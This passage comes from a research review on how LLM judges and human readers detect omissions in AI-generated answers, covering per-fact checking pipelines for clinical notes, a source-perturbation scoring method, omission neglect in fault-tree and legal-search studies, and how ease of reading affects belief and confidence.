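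The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, compared with about $0.05 for the single prompt, but its flags identify the missing fact. A warning such as "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" is much more useful than a score of nine.

### Why closed questions help

The list alone explains only part of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the pipeline's list of facts but still gave one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, discrimination reached 0.79. Extra reasoning without a list raised the ordinary judge's discrimination to 0.67, but it also improved detection of added or altered content, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions remained.

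Averaging the verdicts loses much of the benefit. One missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, even if it is a drug allergy. Coverage averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, so a threshold could hardly separate them. On one set of notes, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of those with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms. Coverage is a good way to compare answers, but checking the heavily weighted points one by one is better for catching dangerous gaps.

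A longer list can also make the check less accurate. A simpler version of the method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no reasonable note includes everything that came up. Deciding which points belong on a tenant's reference list is difficult for the same reason.

The method's success calls for some caution, partly because the pipeline closely resembles the procedure that produced the test notes, which may have given it an advantage. However, the simpler version used different prompts and ranked pairs about as well. In ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which was which sided with the pipeline every time, but that physician was Fox, who designed the study. For about three quarters of the real notes it correctly flagged, the pipeline gave a fact that matched the panel's finding, according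 to a rough comparison of wording.

Both versions nearly always missed a deletion when the note still mentioned the deleted fact somewhere else. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was almost always under a different heading, where a hurried reader could miss it, though one could argue that these deletions don't need flagging because the information is still there. The pipeline was also worse than the ordinary judges at ranking notes with added or altered content, since an invented finding doesn't lower coverage. Anyone who uses it needs a second judge to check for false statements.

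### Tracing one fact from the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, approach the closed question differently. Instead of asking a judge whether a summary contains a fact, they change the fact in the source and see whether the summary becomes less likely. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a fact in the source, such as "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well."
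2. Replace it with a plausible alternative, such as "Nearly two thirds", and leave the rest of the source alone.
3. Have a language model calculate how probable the summary is, word fragment by word fragment, given the original source. The score ℓ is the average logarithm of these probabilities.
4. Calculate the score again with the altered source and the same summary.
5. Subtract the second score from the first, and average the result over up to three different replacements.

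In symbols, for a summary S, a source X and an altered source X′:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

If the summary mentions "three quarters", it fits the altered source badly, so Δ, the drop in its score, is large. If the summary leaves the schools out, the change barely affects its score. For example, if the first summary's score falls from −1.20 to −1.50 and the second's from −1.10 to −1.12, Δ is 0.30 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

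Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that covers a chosen fact and one that omits it. They report the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a method gives a higher omission score to a random summary with the omission than to a random summary without it. Guessing gives 0.50. Across four open-weight models, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

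Several controls show that the signal is related to the chosen fact. Using replacements that belonged to other facts lowered the score to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting unrelated text gave results close to chance. Deleting the fact itself worked about as well as replacing it, so the matched alternatives may not be necessary.

In the last control, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also made summaries less probable. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the score was only 0.591 to 0.624. Much of what the method detects is therefore shared wording, so it may treat a point as omitted when the answer covers it in different words.

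The method also can't replace a reference list, because someone has to choose the facts. It could do the checking in a pipeline like Fox and colleagues', but the methods it was compared with here ran on small models, so it is unclear whether it would beat a strong judge that answers yes or no. It also needs the model's probabilities for text the model didn't write, which some commercial services don't provide.

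### Do people miss omissions in the same way?

A study of physicians suggests that omissions may not always be harder to catch than other errors. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

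This may be because physicians know what such a message should contain, as hiring committees know what belongs in a reference letter. If so, the result is weak evidence about patients or tenants. The study also used texts other than the clinical notes, so the comparison with model judges is only tentative.

Other human reviewers have done better on easier tasks. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them. In another study, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, where the surrounding sentence can reveal the gap.

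Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected mental-health chatbot answers that people had labelled for invented content and missing information. An omission might be a reply to someone with thoughts of self-harm that suggests talking to a friend but gives no crisis line. One existing detection method caught 16% of the omissions in their data and none of the invented content, the reverse of the usual pattern for model judges.

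Fox and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in the task and the measure. F1 depends heavily on how common each problem is. In the public dataset that Hussain and colleagues used, 243 of 994 answers had invented content and 511 had omissions. A judge that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.39 on invented content and 0.68 on omissions. But this difference in frequency can't explain why the existing method caught a larger share of omissions, so the pattern in clinical notes may not hold for every kind of answer.

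### Does polish or length raise completeness ratings?

If a judge's score barely changes when a fact is removed, something else must determine most of the score. Style is an obvious candidate, but the clinical-notes study can't test this because the two notes in each pair have nearly the same wording and length.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that raters in many studies judged models' answers more complete, informative or helpful than physicians'. The models' answers also tended to be longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often found the drafts at least as adequate in content as clinicians' replies, and the drafts were generally longer. But in real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts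 before sending them.

These comparisons can't show that style or length misled the raters. A longer reply has room for more content, so the raters may have been right to prefer it. If the model's reply covers seven of ten points and the physician's covers four, a rater who counted carefully would prefer the model's reply, and so would one who noticed only its length. The edits don't show that raters were misled either, since clinicians may have been correcting tone or facts as well as filling gaps. Length is still a poor guide to coverage, since Huang and colleagues found that much longer reports could cover less.

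A fairer test changes an answer's style but keeps its content. Nakarmi and colleagues did this with their water-quality answers and found no significant change in completeness ratings. However, they tested friendlier wording and did not isolate the effects of headings, organisation or length, which are more likely to make an answer look thorough.

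## What readers assume about information they cannot see

Readers may believe that an answer is complete simply because they treat whatever is in front of them as enough, regardless of how well it reads. If so, a tenant who reads six points about leases will assume that six points are roughly all there is, even if the model had written them in clumsy fragments.

If this rival explanation is right and people ignore what they can't see, plainer prose won't help them notice that an answer is incomplete, and something has to show them that information is missing.

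### A decision with half the arguments missing

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested the rival explanation on 1,261 people in the United States. Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay and hope for rain, or merge with another school. The full article, read by 252 people, contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 people read a version with only the arguments for merging and the neutral point, and 506 read one with only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral point. Each short version contained four of the full article's seven points, a coverage of 0.57, which is close to that of the lease answer.

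Readers of the short versions were not told that they were missing anything. All the readers recommended what the school board should do. About half of those with a short version then rated the information they had, and the rest read a second article with the missing arguments.

Readers of the short and full versions rated their information as equally adequate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.022. They also felt equally able to make a competent decision, with averages of 0.80 or 0.81 in every group.

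Among people who read the full article, 55% recommended merging, compared with 88% of those who saw only the arguments for merging and 23% of those who saw only the arguments against. People in every group expected most others to agree with them. An earlier experiment by the same team gave similar results.

People with less information were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one, at 0.71 on average against 0.65. This may be less because the short versions contained less information than because they were one-sided and gave readers no reason to hesitate. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) summarises an older study by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, in which clinicians received information about a patient in stages and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. In the school experiment, more information lowered confidence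 instead, probably because the extra arguments conflicted with the first ones. A research agent that finds only one side of a scientific dispute could therefore leave its users more certain than a complete report would.

### Adequate is not the same as complete

The adequacy scale is an imprecise measure of beliefs about coverage. It combines five qualities, which are whether the information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and only the first concerns how much information there was. If the scale is a plain average, a drop of 0.10 in the quantity rating would lower the overall score by 0.02, which is within the confidence interval. Readers of the short versions could therefore have noticed a slight lack of information without a detectable change in the score.

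People who read only half the arguments probably didn't notice much missing. Participants also rated on a slider whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision. The average answer was about two thirds of the way along in every group, whether people had read half the arguments or all of them.

Neither question measured how much of the relevant information people thought they had. A tenant can think six points are adequate for signing a lease and still believe that a lawyer would check twelve. Many participants in the school experiment seem to have thought similarly that they knew enough but not everything. When Gehlbach and colleagues asked participants whether they still had questions about important details, the average answer was near the middle of the slider. Participants' curiosity to read a second article averaged 0.70.

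It was fairly reasonable for readers to assume they had enough information. Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, an experimenter who asks for a recommendation should supply the information needed to make it. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their readers had no way of knowing that arguments were missing, and argue that people outside experiments are often in the same position.

The effect on decisions was largely reversible. Among people who then read the missing arguments, 64% of one group and 68% of the other kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that 52% overall favoured merging, close to the 55% among those who had read everything at once. Their average confidence also fell, from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would persist, and suggest that they didn't because nobody had strong opinions about a fictional school. Few tenants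 have strong opinions about sublet clauses either, so a tenant who sees the four missing points in time will probably take them into account.

### A gap with a label on it

Unlike readers of the school articles, people in a well-known 1978 experiment had a clear sign that information was missing, and they still allowed too little for it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*, a chapter on how people judge risks.

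The researchers showed college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category called "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned all the students that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

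Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39.0% under the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If students who saw the diagram without those three branches had allowed for what was missing, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

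These estimates come closer to measuring perceived coverage than anything in the school experiment. Somebody who puts 14.0% of failures under "all other problems" believes the listed branches cover 86.0% of them. Students who saw the full diagram put only 53.2% under those branches, so the overestimate is about 33 percentage points.

| Who estimated, and which branches were missing | Share put under "all other problems" | Share needed to allow for the missing branches | Overestimate of coverage |
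|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 33 points |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 38 points |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 23 points |

The benchmark in each row comes from estimates by similar people who saw the full diagram, not from records of real breakdowns. The groups were also small. Between 26 and 29 students saw each pruned diagram, and the group of mechanics had 16 people.

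The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. With the same three branches removed, they moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", whereas the students moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh given that difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully.

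A second experiment repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned diagram thought starting failures of any kind were less likely than did people who saw the full one. An incomplete list of dangers can apparently make the whole activity look safer, which is worrying for someone deciding whether to sign a lease.

### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates.

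One explanation for why people underestimate the causes a diagram leaves out is availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a diagram without a starting-system branch doesn't bring starter motors to mind. A second explanation is ambiguity, because some causes fit under more than one branch. A person who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter might count it as a battery problem if the diagram has no starting-system branch. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the diagram included all the major causes, and that little is missing.

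To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow gave people more or less credible stories about the diagram. They also separately observed which causes people came up with and how those people sorted them. Biased availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever categories overlapped, but credibility accounted for none of the underestimation.

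Ambiguous category names make the overestimates in the table harder to interpret. Someone who files a starter problem under "battery" has thought of the problem but read the category more broadly than the researchers did. Similarly, a tenant reading an answer about a lease might take "the total cost" to include a roommate's unpaid rent, and so believe that the answer covers it. That belief would still be harmful, because the answer never mentions the roommate, but it would come from a vague heading rather than a failure to imagine the risk.

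The credibility result is more relevant to polish. Polished prose would presumably make an answer seem more complete by suggesting a competent author who wouldn't leave out anything important. If a credible source made no difference to how much people thought was missing, that explanation looks doubtful. But Russo and Kolzow varied the story around the diagram, and readers may react differently to the quality of the diagram itself. They also found that people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree contains.

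Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that engineers who judge a fault tree to be complete probably rely in part on how complete and incomplete trees have looked in the past. Strigini bases this argument on the psychological literature and did not test it. If it is right, an answer that looks thorough could deceive experienced readers in particular, since they know what thorough answers look like.

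### Lawyers who thought they had found most of it

The two lawyers studied in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) made this mistake despite their experience. They were defending a company in a large lawsuit over the construction of San Francisco's BART railway, and they used an IBM system called STAIRS to search nearly 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. They had said they needed to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request.

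The lawyers made 51 requests, and paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A request was finished only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They took random samples from parts of the collection likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents hadn't come from their own searches. For the 40 requests Blair and Maron scored, the searches had found on average 20% of the relevant documents. That figure is a maximum, because the samples didn't cover the whole collection.

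If signing off meant the lawyers believed they had reached 75% coverage, they overestimated it by at least 55 percentage points. Blair and Maron infer this belief from the written statements and don't report asking for an estimate. Their inference is plausible, since they describe the lawyers as astonished by the results.

Most of the missed documents used different words from the search. A search for "accident" didn't find documents in which the people responsible wrote "unfortunate situation". Documents about a device known as "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours finding these names and stopped only because they ran out of time. The lawyers' mistaken belief is a more lasting result than the 20% figure, which is a poor guide to today's search systems because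 they match meanings as well as words.

The lawyers had little chance of noticing the gap. They recognised an important document almost every time they saw one, but nobody could have listed from memory everything relevant in 350,000 pages. Language models show a similar difference between judging items and listing them. The documents the lawyers retrieved also looked good, because 79% of them were relevant.

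Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers had taken a high share of relevant documents in their results as a sign that few relevant ones were missing. Mistaking polish for coverage is a similar error, since in both cases people judge what they can't see by the quality of what they can. When the lawyers accepted the first set of results, 85.4% of the documents were relevant, compared with 62.1% for requests that needed substantial revision. Blair and Maron compared each figure with the average for all requests and found no statistically significant difference, so the idea remains possible but unproven. Comparing the two groups with each other would have been a more sensitive test. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the figure for revised requests includes the results of every search, and extra searching tends to bring in more irrelevant documents.

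Trust in the product may also have played a part. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) recalls that IBM said its internal studies showed the system finding 80% to 90% of relevant documents, and that many users were convinced a system that searched the full text needed nothing more. Responding to the original study, the information scientist Gerard Salton said that finding 20% was typical of working systems, or even good. If so, lawyers using other products at the time would probably have been just as wrong.

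### When people notice a gap

People tend to judge from the information they have without allowing for what is missing, which consumer researchers call *omission neglect*. A shopper may rate a camera highly for its lens and price, and be just as confident in that rating when the description leaves out battery life. Work by the psychologists Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu suggests that shoppers are more likely to notice the omission when they know the type of product well or compare the product with another whose description includes the missing feature.

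Knowledge seems to have helped the mechanics in the same way. They could supply some of the missing branches from experience, though not enough. It didn't help the lawyers much, perhaps because knowing a case well is different from knowing what every engineer called a faulty device. Doing the searches themselves made no clear difference either. When a lawyer repeated five requests without the paralegal, the lawyer found 15.2% of the relevant documents and the paralegal had found 10.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

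Comparing two answers can reveal a gap even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. If the tenant gets a second answer that covers subletting, insurance and unpaid rent from roommates, they can see that the first one left out roommates. The second answer needn't be complete or well written, as long as it leaves out different things. Two answers from the same model may not help much, because they may well omit the same points.

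A label alone is less effective. The students had a category called "all other problems" and were told that the list was probably incomplete, but they still filled in only a small part of what was missing. They knew that something was missing, but not how much or what it was.

### What this means for a test of polish

Polished prose was not necessary for any of these overestimates. The students looked at a labelled diagram, and the lawyers read letters, memos and meeting minutes, some with spelling mistakes. An overestimate of 30 percentage points for a chatbot answer is not evidence that polish caused the error, because students overestimated by about as much from a list of car parts.

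The studies don't rule out an effect of polish either, because none of them varied it. Every version of the school article may have read well, and good writing could have raised everyone's ratings by the same amount. The fault tree was a tidy diagram, and a scrawled list with the same branches might have made students more suspicious.

Omission neglect also limits how much difference researchers could find between polished and clumsy versions of an answer. If readers of the clumsy version already believe it covers 95% of what matters, polish can add at most five percentage points. Polish could have a larger effect on readers who know something about the subject, because a clumsy answer might prompt them to ask what else is missing. A study that recruits only complete novices could find no effect of polish because they would have trusted either version.

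## What ease of reading does to belief

Polish could add to an overestimate of coverage by making an answer easy to read. Psychologists have a well-developed account of how this might happen. Suppose the tenant reads the lease answer without having to reread a sentence. The tenant feels the ease, perhaps only as a vague sense that the answer is right. People tend to notice a feeling like this more readily than its cause, so the tenant treats the ease as information about the content and believes the six points a little more than if they were clumsily written. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a claim that is easy to process is more likely to "feel right".

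The feeling of ease is often useful. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) gives the example of people leaving an exam. If it felt easy, they expect to have done well, and they are right often enough to keep trusting such feelings.

This explains why a reader might believe what an answer says. Believing that the answer leaves nothing out is a further step, which experiments on ease have mostly not tested.

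### Print, repetition and coherence

Good writing is only one of many things that make a statement easy to read, as the review by Schwarz and colleagues shows. Experiments on belief usually vary this ease by showing people some statements twice or printing some more clearly than others.

Neither method reproduces much of what makes a well-written answer easy to read. A chatbot displays all its answers in the same clear font, and the tenant probably reads this one only once. Good writing adds coherence, meaning that each sentence follows from the last and the parts fit together as a whole.

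Coherence is also a better reason for belief than print or repetition. A logically valid argument is easier to follow than a muddled one and may well deserve more trust, whereas printing a statement in blue ink has no bearing on whether it is true. But coherence is a poor sign that a text is complete, because leaving out awkward material can make it more coherent. People who read a one-sided article about the school were more confident than those who read both sides.

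Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, describe an experiment that did vary coherence, in a very simple form. People read sets of three words that either belonged together or didn't. After coherent sets, their smiling muscles were more active and their frowning muscles relaxed. This suggests that coherence feels pleasant, but three words are much simpler than an answer about leases, and facial muscle activity doesn't show what people believed.

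### Clear print

Reber and Schwarz (1999) reported the best-known experiment on print legibility in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder.

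The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often than chance. The difference was small. The clearer colours shifted judgments by about 0.13 standard deviations (an effect size, or d, of 0.13).

The experiment separates ease of reading from content unusually well, because the colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is. People often had to guess in the task, and a slight feeling of ease may count for more when a person has little else to go on. A tenant who knows nothing about leases is in a similar position.

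People can also learn to distrust text that is easy to read. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes experiments in which the psychologist Christian Unkelbach first repeated the colour result, then added a training phase where the easy-to-read statements tended to be false. After the training, people's answers reversed. Readers who kept finding gaps in polished answers might learn to distrust polish in the same way.

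### Repeated statements

Far more research concerns repetition. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have met it before, which psychologists call the truth effect or the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of 51 studies. The effect size was 0.39 between people's first and second ratings of the same statement, and 0.50 between ratings of repeated and new statements.

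Both figures are less certain than they look. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, note that 23 of the 51 studies didn't report standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues had to fill them in from other studies. The Dechêne article also included no formal check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Henderson and colleagues had planned a new meta-analysis but dropped it because they thought the older papers reported too little to support one.

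Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, they estimated an effect size of 0.37. They had to fill in many missing values, but different ways of doing so moved the estimate only between 0.35 and 0.44. Repetition therefore seems to have a real and modest effect on belief.

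Ease may not explain the whole effect. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) cites an experiment in which people read a statement and later judged its contradiction. They responded to the contradiction faster than to new statements, which suggests that it was easier to process, yet they rated it as less true. If ease were the whole explanation, they should have believed it more. In their own experiments, with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell found that reading one statement could change belief in others that it implied or ruled out. In one pair, the first statement was that no US astronauts had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, and the second was that the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in 2003, which is true but conflicts with the first. People seem to partly absorb what they read, even when told it may be false. The figure of 0.37 therefore doesn't measure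 the effect of ease alone.

Repetition also makes people surer of their judgments. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed 29,490 judgments from 247 people in three datasets. Participants first sorted statements, such as "Bob Dylan works part-time as a winemaker", into subject categories. Ten minutes later they saw 30 of these statements mixed with 30 new ones, judged each true or false, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They did the same with other statements a week later.

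After ten minutes, confidence was 0.62 to 0.75 points higher for repeated statements, depending on the data set. After a week, the difference had shrunk to between 0.15 and 0.30 points. Whether the statements were true did not systematically affect these results. In the ten-minute test, repetition raised confidence even when people judged a statement false, so it did more than make them agree.

Stump and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought people's confidence depends mostly on how good a story they can tell about what they see, "even if they see little". This is similar to the worry that readers will mistake a polished answer for a complete one. But the experiment varied how often people had seen a statement, and did not test how they react when part of the evidence is missing.

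Ease of reading may also affect belief only by contrast. Both papers by Stump and colleagues mention an experiment that found a truth effect only when people saw easy and difficult statements mixed together. If the same holds for prose, a tenant who reads chatbot answers all day may not find them more believable for being smooth, because they all feel alike. The effect would be stronger for somebody who had just struggled through a badly written housing website.

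### Popular science and the easiness effect

Research on popular science is closer to the tenant's situation, because people read whole texts and then decide what to do with them. Its main finding is that after reading an easy text on a scientific question, lay readers tend to trust its claims more and feel better able to judge them without an expert. This is called the *easiness effect*.

*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues with 73 German adults. Each participant imagined four friends with health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and read a published article on each question. Two articles came from the popular press and two from sources for medical professionals, but the researchers hid the sources from participants. Readers found both kinds credible, but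 after the popular articles they agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own understanding, and felt less need to consult an expert.

Because the articles were real, they differed in more than how easy they were to read. The professional ones kept technical details that the popular ones dropped, and those details may have made readers cautious by showing them how complicated the subject was. This would still matter for coverage, since a text that omits the complications would leave its readers more confident. But the omission would be the cause, and the better prose might have had no effect.

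*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports a later experiment that worded the same argument in easy and difficult ways. The easy versions replaced the many technical terms and abbreviations in the difficult versions with familiar words. The 43 participants were students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words. Two fitted this belief and two attributed climate change to natural causes, with one easy and one difficult text in each pair.

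These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| What participants rated | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in deciding from what they now knew | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish for more information before deciding | 5.02 | 5.63 | 5.30 | 5.33 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
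| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

For texts that fitted the students' beliefs, easy wording raised their confidence by about a point and lowered their wish for an expert by about as much. For the other texts, no difference between the easy and difficult versions was statistically significant. Scharrer and colleagues think that disagreeing with a text reminds readers how little they know, much as difficult wording does. A tenant with no strong views about leases wouldn't get that reminder from disagreement. Earlier studies also found the easiness effect with invented topics that readers couldn't have had an opinion on.

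The sample was small, and the texts varied in jargon, which is only one part of what makes writing hard to read. Jargon is arguably not part of polish at all, since a fluent lawyer can write a well-organised page that few tenants would understand.

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found a weaker version of the effect in short animated videos about psychology studies. They randomly assigned 179 students to watch videos of either the original scientific abstracts or plain-language summaries. Students rated the plain versions 5.16 out of 7 for credibility, against 4.56 for the scientific ones. Their confidence that they could evaluate the study averaged 3.52 after the plain versions and 3.11 after the scientific ones. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so even students who watched the plain videos were, on average,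 fairly modest about their abilities.

### When easy text does no harm

The largest experiment on lay summaries found no easiness effect on trust. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) gave 1,467 lay readers four short summaries each, varying how easy the text was and how scientific it sounded. A scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy, but ease affected neither. The team had registered its plan in advance, which makes the null result harder to dismiss. That result is about trust, though, and the easiness effect also includes readers' confidence in their own judgment.

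Greater confidence can also be justified. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, an experiment with 166 people, readers felt better able to make a decision after reading plain-language summaries than after reading scientific abstracts, and they also understood the findings more accurately. People who understand more should be more confident, so a rise in confidence is a problem only if it exceeds the gain in understanding. Likewise, if a chatbot's clear prose helps the tenant understand the clause about guarantors, the tenant can reasonably feel somewhat more confident about that clause.

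Fort and Shulman tested whether ease makes people worse at spotting false statements. They gave 1,019 people an easy or a difficult task, such as naming two technology company leaders or eight, and then asked them to judge 20 statements true or false. People rated the easy tasks as easier (4.85 out of 7, against 3.71), but both groups told true statements from false ones about equally well, scoring 0.98 and 0.99 on a measure where 0 means guessing.

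Fort and Shulman also report that ease helped indirectly. People who found the task easier tended to feel better informed about current events, and those who felt better informed were slightly more accurate. This evidence is weak because the group with the easy task felt no better informed on average than the other group, and participants rated how informed they felt only after judging the statements, which may have affected their ratings. The experiment is better evidence that a passing feeling of ease does no harm than that it helps. It also couldn't test whether a text's own smoothness hides its faults, because the ease came from a separate task.

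Fort and Shulman cite a more encouraging earlier study. People who saw health information as an infographic were more confident and better at identifying false health news than people who read an ordinary news story. The easier format may have left them more attention for the content.

Some early experiments suggested that making text harder to read makes people more careful, but later research has cast doubt on this. In the early experiments, people gave more reflective answers to trick questions in a font that was hard to read. They were also more likely to notice the mistake in a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark (the ark was Noah's). Antes and colleagues note that when odd-looking material did improve accuracy, it may have done so by standing out and attracting attention. A developer therefore has little reason to expect that worse typography or prose would make readers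 look for what an answer omits, and either would make the answer harder to use.

### Noticing where the ease comes from

If people misread ease as a sign of truth, they should do so less when they have another explanation for the feeling. Stump and colleagues tested this in the second experiment of their 2021 paper. They told one group that images flashed too briefly to see might affect how they felt while judging statements. This was untrue, but it gave participants another explanation for any pleasant feeling. This group showed a smaller truth effect than people who weren't given the explanation.

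Psychologists call this discounting. A false story about people's feelings could reduce the truth effect, which supports the idea that those feelings cause part of it. But the story didn't significantly change how confident people were in their answers. A remedy that works by discounting might therefore lower belief in a chatbot's statements while leaving users as sure of their judgments as before.

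Readers may not think to discount ease of reading unless prompted. After each climate text, Scharrer and colleagues asked students to write to a friend explaining their opinion of the claim. About a third of the letters about difficult texts gave the difficulty as a reason. Only 14% of the letters about easy texts mentioned the text's clarity when it fitted the students' beliefs, and 7% when it didn't. A tenant would probably notice that an answer was clumsy and become a little suspicious, but would be less likely to notice that a smooth answer had made them less suspicious.

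Explaining the problem in general terms has not worked well. Salzmann and colleagues showed about half their participants a four-and-a-half-minute video on the easiness effect, its causes and how to resist it. Credibility ratings averaged 4.75 with the video and 4.90 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and confidence ratings barely changed. Participants watched at home and may not have paid attention. In other experiments, telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the easiness effect but did not remove it.

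What people do while reading seems to matter more. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the truth effect was 0.47 when people simply read the statements the first time and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. It fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, when they had to judge whether each statement was true. Warning people at first reading that some statements might be false made no significant difference. Judging may help because it makes people recall what they already know, but the benefit seems to wear off after about two days. Judging completeness while reading might help similarly, but a tenant has much less to recall about what an answer about a lease should contain.

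### From belief to coverage

Most of these experiments asked people whether something was true, whether they trusted it or how confident they felt. Applying the results to how complete an answer seems is an inference, and an especially uncertain one for the truth effect. Ease can make a statement seem truer, but an omitted point has no text to be easy or hard to read. The tenant could become surer of all six points and still think a good answer would have ten.

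The easiness effect is closer to the belief that an answer is complete, because readers seem to take ease of reading as a sign that they understand the subject. In the study of health articles, Scharrer and colleagues suggested that simplified texts may give readers the impression of having "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016). They offered this as an explanation but didn't measure it.

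Two of the experiments included questions about whether readers had enough information. Salzmann and colleagues asked students whether they could make a decision "without needing any further information", such as the full paper or an expert's advice. The average was 3.14 out of 7 for the plain videos and 2.92 for the scientific ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of 81 and 98 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.2 to 0.6 points.

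The climate experiment gives clearer evidence of an effect. When a text fitted their beliefs, students wanted further information less if the text was easy (5.02) than if it was difficult (5.63), though even after an easy text they wanted quite a lot. The question also covered using that information to decide for themselves, so the answers partly reflect how independent the students felt.

Wanting more information is an uncertain sign of how complete people think a text is. They may want to read on because a clear text has interested them, or stop because a difficult one has tired them. Salzmann and colleagues found no significant difference in how much students wanted to see the full paper or watch more on the topic. They also cite an earlier experiment in which plain summaries made readers more eager to see the full article.

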